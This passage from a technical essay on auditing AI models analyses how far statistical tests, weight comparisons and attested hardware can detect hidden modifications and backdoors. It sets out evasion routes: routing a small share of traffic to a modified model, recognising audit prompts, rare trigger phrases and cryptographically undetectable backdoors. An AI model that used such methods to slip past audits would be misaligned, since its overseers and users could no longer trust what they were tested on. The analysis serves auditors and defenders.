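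This section uses the divergence on the harm distribution as a proxy for harm. The proxy is crude, because a change in spelling can increase the divergence as much as a change in advice. But a modification can only do damage on these prompts by changing the outputs, so a limit on the divergence also limits the damage.

### The most harm an evidence budget allows

Suppose a change gives the auditor at most ε nats of evidence over n samples. The most harm it can do is the largest value of ½ΔᵀF_hΔ for which

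n × ½ΔᵀF_aΔ ≤ ε.

If F_a has no null directions, the substitution u = F_a^(1/2) Δ turns this constraint into ‖u‖² ≤ 2ε/n. The harm becomes ½uᵀMu, where M = F_a^(−1/2) F_h F_a^(−1/2). It is largest when u points along the top eigenvector of M, and so

largest harm = (ε/n) × λ_max.

Here λ_max is the largest generalised eigenvalue of F_h with respect to F_a, meaning the largest λ for which some non-zero v satisfies F_h v = λF_a v. It is the most harm per nat of evidence that a change in any direction can do.

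For example, let F_a = diag(1, 0.0001) and F_h = diag(1, 0.1), with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. Along the first direction, harm and evidence are equal, so a change can do at most 0.00001 nats of harm. Along the second, harm is 1,000 times the evidence, so a change can have a length of up to 0.45 and do up to 0.01 nats of harm.

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can shift the probability of any event on the harm distribution by at most 7 percentage points. A response that the reference model gives half the time could rise to about 57%. The probability of a rare response can grow by a larger factor, and a response with a probability of 0.001 could become about eight times as likely.

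The budget ε determines how likely the auditor is to catch the change. At 0.1 nats, the separation d is √(2ε), or 0.45, and the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the change 12% of the time. To find out what could escape a test with 95% power, the auditor must set ε to 5.4 nats, which multiplies the limit by 54. If the auditor must search 1,000 dimensions with a chi-squared test, ε is about 79 nats.

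Unlike the count of resolved directions, λ_max doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling the weights transforms both matrices in the same way. Symmetry directions are null under both matrices, so the auditor can leave them out. If a direction is null under F_a but not under F_h, λ_max is infinite and the audit sets no limit on the harm. Almost every direction appears to be of this kind when F_a is estimated from a few hundred gradients, so computing λ_max for a large model is not practical without much better estimates.

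The same two matrices appear in a statistical problem with no adversary. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study a learner who trains on n examples from one distribution of inputs and makes predictions on another. The error is of order Tr(F_h F_a⁻¹)/n, with F_a for the training inputs and F_h for the new ones. This trace is the sum of the generalised eigenvalues, while the harm from a worst-case change depends on the largest. In the example, the trace is 1,001, almost all of it from the second direction.

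They also prove that no other method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor if the true distribution belongs to the assumed family of models. An auditor therefore can't make up for poorly chosen prompts by reweighting the answers afterwards. Control engineers work with a similar limit. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) analyzes how much tampering can degrade a system at a given level of stealth, measured by KL divergence.

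### Sending some prompts from the harm distribution

The auditor can limit the harm without estimating any matrix, by drawing a share w of the audit prompts from the harm distribution. The new audit has the Fisher matrix (1 − w)F_a + wF_h. Since ΔᵀF_aΔ is never negative, the evidence per sample is at least w × ½ΔᵀF_hΔ, and a change that stays within the budget satisfies

harm ≤ ε/(nw).

The limit is the same for every direction, including those that were null before. In the example, with w = 0.1, the limit is 0.0001 nats. The table gives the exact maximum for several shares, again with 10,000 samples and a budget of 0.1 nats.

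| Share from the harm distribution | Most harm per nat of evidence | Largest harm (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 91 | 0.00091 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.000099 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.00002 |

A share of 10% cuts the largest harm about a hundredfold, and a share of 1% cuts it elevenfold. With the 10% share, the largest possible shift in the probability of any event falls from 7 percentage points to 0.7. The auditor loses at most a tenth of the evidence from the original prompts and can make up for it with 11% more samples.

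The argument also works for large changes, such as a rewritten system prompt or a different model. The average KL divergence over the audit is (1 − w) times its average over the original prompts plus w times its average over the harm distribution. Neither term can be negative, so the average over the harm distribution is at most 1/w times the average over the audit.

This limit applies to the average over the harm distribution. If all the harm occurs on a fraction s of those prompts, the limit on the average over that fraction is ε/(nws). An auditor who draws 1,000 harmful prompts from a hundred topics has strong evidence about harmful requests in general but only about ten samples on any one topic.

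### When the auditor cannot sample the harm distribution

The auditor may be unable to draw such prompts, because they could involve private documents, long sessions in which an agent uses tools, or topics that nobody thought to test. The bound still holds if the audit draws every harmful prompt with at least w times its probability under the harm distribution. Broad sampling can therefore replace targeted sampling, though it takes more prompts to reach the same limit. If harmful requests make up one in a thousand ordinary user prompts, an auditor who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts has w = 0.001 and a limit of 0.01 nats. An auditor who doesn't know that share can't calculate the limit.

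Imitations of harmful prompts are also only a partial substitute for real ones. An ordinary modification would probably affect a real request and a good imitation in much the same way, but a deliberate one might not. The proof does not cover prompts that the audit distribution excludes.

The same problem arises if the provider can predict the audit. If the auditor always sends the same 1,000 prompts and the provider knows the list, the audit distribution is the list itself, and the bound doesn't apply to any other prompt. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this situation for models that make yes-or-no decisions. An auditor wants to estimate the difference in approval rates between two groups of people. The auditor queries a model on a set of inputs, after which the platform may switch to any other model of the same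 kind that gives the same answers on that set.

If a kind of model can fit any pattern of answers, an auditor can learn nothing about a model's answers on other inputs from its answers on the audited ones. Godinot and colleagues prove that in this case no strategy for choosing inputs does better than random sampling, even if the auditor picks each input in light of earlier answers. In their experiments with common models for tabular data, those with more capacity to fit arbitrary answers were also easier to manipulate without changing their audited answers. They did not test language models, but these have a very large capacity.

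Sensitive prompts, such as border inputs, therefore help detect changes made without regard to the audit, but not changes designed around a known list of prompts. Fresh random prompts restore the bound, because the provider has to choose the modification before the auditor draws them. If a modification visibly alters the responses to 1% of the harm distribution, 300 fresh prompts from that distribution will include at least one affected prompt 95% of the time, while a list the provider has already seen might include none.

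An auditor can also keep secret what it expects to find. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that wants its answers to look fair without arousing suspicion. The platform can't directly optimise its answers to match expectations it doesn't know, though it can still guess them. New prompts should also look like ordinary use, because a provider that can recognise audit traffic can answer it from the reference model. The audit then gives no evidence of a change, however the auditor sampled the prompts.

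Access to a model's internal layers may help an auditor more than extra queries do. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise when a developer had answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Using 1,500 small classifiers, they varied the number of queries, the size of the detector and the auditor's access to the internal layers. Access was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. When the task was to estimate unfairness between two groups, queries and computing power mattered more.

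In a third task, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to the last hidden layer helped, but deeper access did not always improve detection of kinds of lie absent from the detector's training data. So an auditor can't count on internal access to reveal a kind of harm they have never seen.

### The square-root law

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking object such as a photograph. The sender alters some of the pixels, and a warden checks the images for alterations. In 1996 the security researcher Ross Anderson suggested that the proportion of an image that the sender can safely alter might fall to zero as the warden sees more data. Andrew Ker later found how fast it falls for batches of independent images. Tomáš Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich then proved the result, now called the square-root law, for images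 in which neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, first derives the law for n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender replaces a fraction β of them with bits that are 1 with probability q. This moves the overall probability of a 1 from p to p + β(q − p), and the total KL divergence is approximately

nβ²(p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)).

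To keep this below a fixed limit as n grows, the sender has to reduce β in proportion to 1/√n. If β falls more slowly, a warden can eventually detect the changes with almost no errors just by counting the 1s. The number of altered bits, nβ, can therefore grow no faster than √n.

If p = 0.5, q = 0.6 and the budget is 0.1 nats, the sender can replace 224 of 10,000 bits (2.2%), or 2,236 of a million (0.22%). The same numbers apply to a provider that sends a random fraction of requests to a modified model, if the auditor repeats a single prompt to which the reference model answers "yes" half the time and the modified model 60% of the time.

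Filler extends the proof to images in which each pixel depends on the one before it and the sender alters each pixel independently. The warden's best test then has a separation d for which

d² = nβ²I,

where I is the Fisher information per pixel about β. For a given risk of detection, the hidden message can have a length proportional to √(n/I), so fourfold Fisher information halves it. Filler and Fridrich (2009), in *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography*, use this to compare methods of hiding messages. Clever coding can add a factor of about log n to the length of the message, but the number of altered pixels still grows only as √n. In an experiment on JPEG images that Filler reproduces, the longest message at a fixed detection error grew as the number of usable image coefficients to the power 0.53.

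The law applies to an audit when a modification smoothly shifts the probabilities of outputs the reference model already produces, on prompts the auditor sends. The size of the change and the resulting shift in probabilities must then shrink as 1/√n to stay within a fixed budget. This agrees with the harm limit of ε/(nw), because harm in nats is proportional to the square of the shift.

If the modified model produces outputs that the reference model never would, the share of requests with such outputs has to shrink even faster, as 1/n.

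The law doesn't hold when the Fisher information is zero. Filler proves that, in his setting, the altered and original images then have exactly the same distribution, and the length of a hidden message can grow in proportion to n. One common method of hiding messages swaps pixel values within fixed pairs, such as 100 and 101. If the pixels are independent and both values in each pair are equally common, the swaps leave no statistical trace.

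Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Information Forensics and Security* that steganographers can't normally achieve perfect concealment because nobody has a perfect statistical model of photographs. But a provider being audited has the reference model, so it knows the original distribution exactly. It could realistically hide a change perfectly on the tested prompts, and if the change lies in a null direction, its effect on other prompts doesn't have to shrink at all.

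Unlike the warden, who inspects every image the sender transmits, the auditor sees only the responses to its own requests. After an audit of 10,000 samples, the provider in the example could send 2.2% of all requests to the modified model, or about 22 million altered responses if users make a billion requests. Total hidden harm grows as the square root of use only if the auditor collects samples in proportion to use.

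### Rare triggers

The Fisher matrix describes changes that are small on every prompt. A trigger is a feature of the prompt, such as a particular phrase, that switches on different behaviour. It can therefore produce a very large change on very few prompts, and the gradient at the reference weights may not reveal that change.

Suppose a trigger appears in one random prompt in a million and the response to it is unmistakable. An auditor needs about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of detection, because the probability that n prompts all miss the trigger is about exp(−n/1,000,000). If the trigger only raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60, the auditor needs about 270 responses to triggered prompts, which takes about 270 million random prompts even if the auditor knows which responses to compare.

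The KL bound for large changes still holds for triggers, but it allows almost any change. With w at one in a million, 10,000 samples and a budget of 0.1 nats, the KL divergence on the triggered prompts can be as high as 10 nats. A change of that size can make a response certain even if the reference model gives it only once in 22,000 attempts.

Behaviour this rare can still affect many people. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. A secret phrase can be far rarer in random text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, so no audit can find a particular one by guessing.

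Researchers have developed better ways to estimate small probabilities when they know which output to look for. The weighted-ensemble method allocates more of its samples to partial responses that seem likely to lead to the target output. However, it searches for rare responses to a fixed prompt, not for rare prompts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, when the probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The method splits the rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly.

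On one-layer and four-layer transformers, this often gave better estimates than the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Methods that search over the input text often found no trigger and estimated zero. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a failed search as evidence that there is no trigger.

Parulekar and Liu's method has two limits in an audit for hidden triggers. It varies activations according to a statistical model of typical ones, so it may give a bad estimate if a trigger produces activations unlike any in the sample. It also needs a target token and a score that rises on the way to the rare event, and someone who hides a trigger has no reason to provide either.

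### Whether a change can stay in flat directions

A change that begins in directions where an audit can barely detect it may move out of them as training continues. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study this to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They compute a Fisher matrix F for a skill, such as refusing, on prompts that call for it. Its top d eigenvectors are the sensitive directions, along which an audit of the same skill would detect changes most easily.

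If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would hardly touch them. With 100 sensitive directions among a billion weights, they would receive on average one ten-millionth of the squared length of the step. Springer and colleagues argue that real training doesn't stay clear of the sensitive directions in this way. They define an alignment instability condition with three parts:

- The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
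- The fine-tuning gradient g is at first nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- The gradient turns towards them as the weights move. Formally, ‖F^(1/2) P(∇g)g‖ is at least γ, where P projects onto the sensitive directions and ∇g is the matrix of derivatives of g.

Their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is ordinary gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by about

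−tg + ½t²(∇g)g.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second bends the path towards them. Measured with F, the movement into the sensitive directions is at least about ½γt². The loss of skill is roughly half the square of this, or γ²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long multiplies the loss by 16. The evidence in an audit on the same prompts grows just as fast, so the auditor then needs only a sixteenth as many samples. If the gradient points partly along a sensitive direction from the start, the loss grows only as t², but it is larger early on.

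The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap. The estimate of the lost skill has an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, and the proof drops it without justification. An appendix extends the result to sensitive directions that rotate during training, but its proof has the same gap.

The two-weight network, whose outputs depend only on the product ab, shows that the gap matters. If training starts at a = b = 1 and the fine-tuning loss is ½(b² − a²), gradient flow gives a = eᵗ and b = e⁻ᵗ. All three parts of the condition hold, with γ at about 0.89, but ab stays at 1, so no output changes. The path bends towards the sensitive direction, but so does the set of weights that produce the same outputs. When the initial direction is exactly null, the growth is still usually fourth-power, but not if the two bends cancel, as they do here.

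Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. Another model then rated their responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings for five of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
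|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data often made the models more harmful, but the Llama model's harmfulness ratings did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics. This contradicts the researchers' statement that all fine-tuning raised the ratings.

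They then computed an overlap score, an approximation of ΔᵀFΔ, for each fine-tuned model. When training updated all the weights, the score was much lower for the benign datasets than for the openly harmful data, and the scores for bad medical and risky financial advice resembled those for the harmful data. The score failed to distinguish a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. A low score also does not guarantee a safe model, since training on school mathematics problems, one of the benign datasets, raised Qwen's rating to 3.42.

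With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to the ratings. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix computed beforehand a poor guide. Its effects may also depend more on curvature, which the score does not include.

These experiments support using ΔᵀFΔ to predict which changes will affect refusals, but they don't test the fourth-power law. The researchers did not measure γ, which they think would take too much computation, or track how the loss of skill grew with training time. Their evidence that F has only a few large eigenvalues is also weak. They estimated F from 100 recorded answers after projecting the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,996 of the estimate's eigenvalues had to be zero.

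The theory gives auditors a reason to expect that ordinary fine-tuning will eventually show up on prompts that test an important skill, even if its first steps lie in flat directions. It does not show that every hidden change will surface, because the theorem covers only gradient descent on a smooth loss, for a short time, when the instability condition holds. It doesn't apply if the gradient never turns towards the sensitive directions, or if someone produced the modified weights in another way, as with a cryptographic backdoor.

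## Auditing the weights themselves

An auditor who can read the served model's weights can look for changes directly instead of inferring them from the outputs. With a trusted copy of the reference model, the auditor can find any change, even one in a null direction, by comparing the two files, but still has to judge what the change does. Without a trusted copy, the auditor can only check whether the weights look like the product of honest training. For some kinds of network, researchers have proved that no test can do this reliably.

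### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, for example, produces 256-bit digests. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification for these functions, any change to the input very probably changes the digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. If the served weights and the reference weights have the same digest, the auditor can treat them as identical.

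Fisher information is irrelevant to comparing hashes of the weights, because the weights are fixed numbers and reading them involves no chance. Small changes escape an audit of outputs because random sampling hides them. In the tiny network described earlier, a hash comparison would immediately detect the change in d from 0 to −8 that the output audit could not, and would also detect a change from 0 to 0.001.

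A regulator can keep only the digest of the approved weights and use it for a later comparison. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for publishing such digests. The publisher lists a hash for every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer, and signs the list. Anyone can then check who published the files and whether they have changed since. A system prompt or serving program that isn't on the list can still change without affecting any digest. Sharif notes in an internet draft that signing also covers only stored files, so it doesn't show that a remote service's answers come from those files.

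A hash comparison does not show how large or harmful a change is. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the digest as completely as replacing the model does. In many audits the weights are also supposed to differ, for instance when a company pays a contractor to fine-tune an approved model. The auditor then already knows the weights have changed and has to find out what the change does.

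### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

An auditor with both sets of weights can compute both models' output probabilities for any prompt, and from them the KL divergence. Detecting the shift from 0.50 to 0.51, which took 27,000 samples before, now takes one run of each model. But this works only for prompts the auditor tries, and a secret trigger phrase is as hard to guess as before.

Inspecting the weights may reveal changes that testing with prompts misses. In the tiny network, an auditor who sees that d is now −8 can work out that the change matters only when x exceeds 3. Nobody can read a billion weights this way, but several studies have found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces that software can detect.

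Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and extracted the main directions of the difference, 20 for each of two matrices in every layer. While running the model, they flagged any input whose activations aligned unusually closely with one of these directions. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false positives below 1%. It works only if someone sends the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand. It also needs the original weights. Without the subtraction, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

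Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement alone is almost useless, because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tunes and looked for the token that stood out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

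Khilar fixed the method before building the triggers for the main test, which makes the result more convincing. The top token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than a billion weights. But the method fails against a trainer who knows which statistic the auditor will use. It also detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than its mechanism, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight the method examines was restored to its original value. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models, since Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

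Neither study tests whether the customer wanted the change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page list of the tokens that a weight change affects most and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The reviewing model had to decide whether the change did anything else that mattered for security. The models under review had 270 million weights and wrote code. A trigger phrase made the backdoored ones write code that contacted the wrong web address.

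| Backdoor (all weights fine-tuned) | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Address with the ending ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Address with the ending ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |

Bulut designed the page with the ".invalid" backdoor in mind, so the other rows are probably a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar backdoor. When the description of the fine-tuning permitted the ".invalid" address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 models, which suggests that it took the customer's intentions into account.

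The reviewer also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. That rate is low for a single review but a problem for a company that screens many models. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the reviewer catches 85% of them, only about one flag in 27 is correct.

Running the models worked better than reading the weights. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. With this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models with the main backdoor. It also flagged 41 of 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA, though it had flagged none of them from the weights. This worked without knowing the trigger because the backdoor also slightly raised the probability of the wrong address on ordinary prompts. An auditor who saw only sampled text could easily miss such a small increase.

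Fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding this average difference to the activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to activations did so for 39%.

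These results are probably better than a real audit would get. The models had trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes, and Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the topic.

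*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same models, each with 4 billion weights. The best method translated the main directions of the weight change into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, its ten highest-ranked tokens included one that named the hidden behaviour. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise them among unrelated ones.

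The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. It had detected that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, which doesn't imply that the phrase activates a backdoor, so an auditor who finds a suspicious phrase this way still has to run the model on it. No single method found all the backdoors. Some that the researchers designed to evade detection escaped the comparisons of outputs and activations, and others escaped the comparison of weights.

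### One sample from a distribution over models

All of these methods compare the suspect model with an original that the auditor trusts. If the company that trained the original may have planted something in it, the auditor has no trusted model to compare against. A matching digest then shows only that the model is the one the company released.

The auditor can still treat the problem as a hypothesis test. Honest training involves chance, because the weights start from random values and the training data arrive in random order. Training the same model twice gives two different sets of weights, so an honest procedure defines a probability distribution over models, and a dishonest procedure defines a different one. The auditor has to decide which distribution the weights came from, using only one sample.

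The limits from the earlier sections apply with n = 1 and with total variation distance and KL divergence measured between the two distributions over models. Querying the model adds no evidence beyond what the weights contain.

One sample can be enough because it contains so many numbers. Suppose honest training produced a million independent, normally distributed weights with a variance of 1, and the dishonest procedure raised the variance by 1%. Each weight would supply only 0.000025 nats of evidence, but together they would supply 25, and an auditor who knew both distributions would almost never be wrong. For a real model, nobody has a formula for the honest distribution, so the auditor would have to estimate it by training many models honestly, which is far too expensive for a large model.

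### A limit on every possible test

In some cases, even perfect knowledge of both distributions would not help. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for a class of feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. Let n be the number of inputs to the network and m the much smaller number of features that the first layer computes from them. The theorem makes three assumptions about the network:

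- The first layer is an m-by-n matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which training leaves unchanged.
- In the rest of the network, a small change of input never causes a very large change of output, and a large change of input never causes a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For any efficient honest training procedure of this kind, there is an efficient dishonest one whose distribution over weights is within a total variation distance of

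Õ(√(m/n)).

The tilde means the formula omits logarithmic factors. If m is 100 and n is a million, √(m/n) is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the backdoor at most 6% of the time, however much computing power the auditor had. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that this limit is nearly exact, because a simple test achieves an advantage over guessing of order √(m/n).

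The backdoor in the theorem lets a dishonest trainer turn any input into a different one that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair of inputs in a reasonable time. A search with unlimited time would find one, but the theorem implies that honest networks of this class contain such pairs too, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

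The theorem is of little use for networks that compress their inputs only slightly. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate their backdoor on a small image model with 784 inputs and 256 features, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, and they leave the exact distance at such sizes to future work. The theorem also does not cover current language models, because their training normally adjusts every layer, including the first.

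### Information limits and computational limits

In an earlier line of results, the evidence may exist but is too hard to extract. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines two forms of undetectability. A backdoor is undetectable with black-box access if no efficient algorithm can find, by querying the model, an input on which it differs from the original. It is undetectable with white-box access if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored weights from honestly trained ones. An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

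Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. Their white-box proof covers only two simple kinds of network built on random features, one of which has a single hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of these white-box backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because others can efficiently find stronger manipulations without the secret key. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that backdoors in some pretrained image classifiers can't be detected efficiently if sparse principal component detection, a statistical problem, is as hard as researchers believe.

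KL divergence and Fisher information don't account for how much computation a test needs. Suppose an auditor receives a file of a million bits and has to decide whether it is truly random or was generated by a cryptographic program from a 256-bit key. The program can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files, so the total variation distance is almost exactly one, and the KL divergence is at least about 693,000 nats. By every formula in the earlier sections, one file is far more than enough to tell the two apart. But the obvious test is to try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys, and for a good program nobody knows a practical alternative.

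So a small divergence means that no test can reliably detect the change, but a large one guarantees only that some test can, and the auditor may be unable to run it. This limitation hardly matters when the auditor samples outputs to look for a specified change. The auditor can compute the probability of each response under both models, so it is easy to calculate the likelihood ratio, which gives the most powerful test. But to audit the weights, the auditor would have to average the likelihood over every secret a dishonest trainer might have chosen, which can be impossible in practice.

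*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds the same division for a defender who tries to recognise a trigger when it arrives. In its model, an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. If the defender has unlimited computation, the chances of success depend essentially on the VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of answers a class of functions can fit. For a defender with limited computation, the paper uses cryptographic obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits. For small decision trees, however, defence is easier than learning the function.

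These theorems don't contradict the studies that found readable traces, because the backdoors in those studies came from training on examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor can't keep its trigger rule cryptographically secret if the rule enters training only through the labels of the training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. The cryptographic backdoors avoid this result because they enter the model in other ways, such as through direct changes to the weights.

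Kaneko's theorem is of limited help to an auditor who only suspects a backdoor. The defender in the theorem needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and this auditor has none. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the backdoor's rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Attested hardware and training records

Hash comparison is the strongest of these tests, but a remote auditor can't hash weights that the provider won't share. Attested hardware offers a way around this through a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and signs statements about it with a secret key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which software in the protected area hashes the weights once at start-up and the hardware signs the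 hash. Another signed statement links each output to that hash, the input and the system prompt. The auditor can then check which model produced an answer without seeing the weights.

This replaces a statistical assumption with assumptions about hardware and software. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing key and the program that computes the digest. Someone also has to check the statements that accompany ordinary users' answers, since a provider could otherwise use the attested machine only for the auditor. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) adds that a digest describes the weights only at the moment of measurement. An attacker might replace them afterwards or interfere with the computation, so the paper proposes a monitor that keeps checking while the model runs. Sampling outputs is still useful because it tests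 what the service returns after the measurement.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require special hardware. They let a provider prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights, but generating the proofs is very slow. The same paper cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the original training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models.

None of this helps if the approved model already contains a backdoor. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) points out that an attested digest ties a model to a file but doesn't record which data and training steps shaped its behaviour. It suggests publishing hashes of the training data in a permanent log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record later. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that sends evidence of the training steps to an outside verifier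 while training runs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers a scheme in which the provider commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both with further proofs.

With such a record, the auditor can check the run that produced the weights instead of guessing whether the weights are legitimate. But a provider that trains faithfully on poisoned data will still have a valid record, so someone also has to inspect the data.

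The record must also cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer who follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data can still plant an undetectable backdoor by choosing these numbers dishonestly. They suggest that the verifier could supply the numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. The same precaution would prevent the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, but it works only if both sides agree on the training procedure in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the customer relies on the provider to design the training as well as run it, and they leave that case open.

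## Stating what a clean result rules out

"No change detected" means little unless the reader knows which changes the audit would have detected. With only 100 samples, an audit finds no change 95% of the time when the probability of "yes" is still 0.50, and 93% of the time when it has risen to 0.51.

### The minimum detectable change

The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that a test catches with a stated probability, at a stated false-alarm rate. For a known direction and error rates of 5% each, the power formula requires nΔᵀFΔ to reach 10.8. The divergence per sample is half of ΔᵀFΔ, so

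minimum detectable change ≈ 5.4/n nats per sample.

With 10,000 samples, this is 0.00054 nats. On the "yes" or "no" prompt, it corresponds to a rise from 0.50 to about 0.516.

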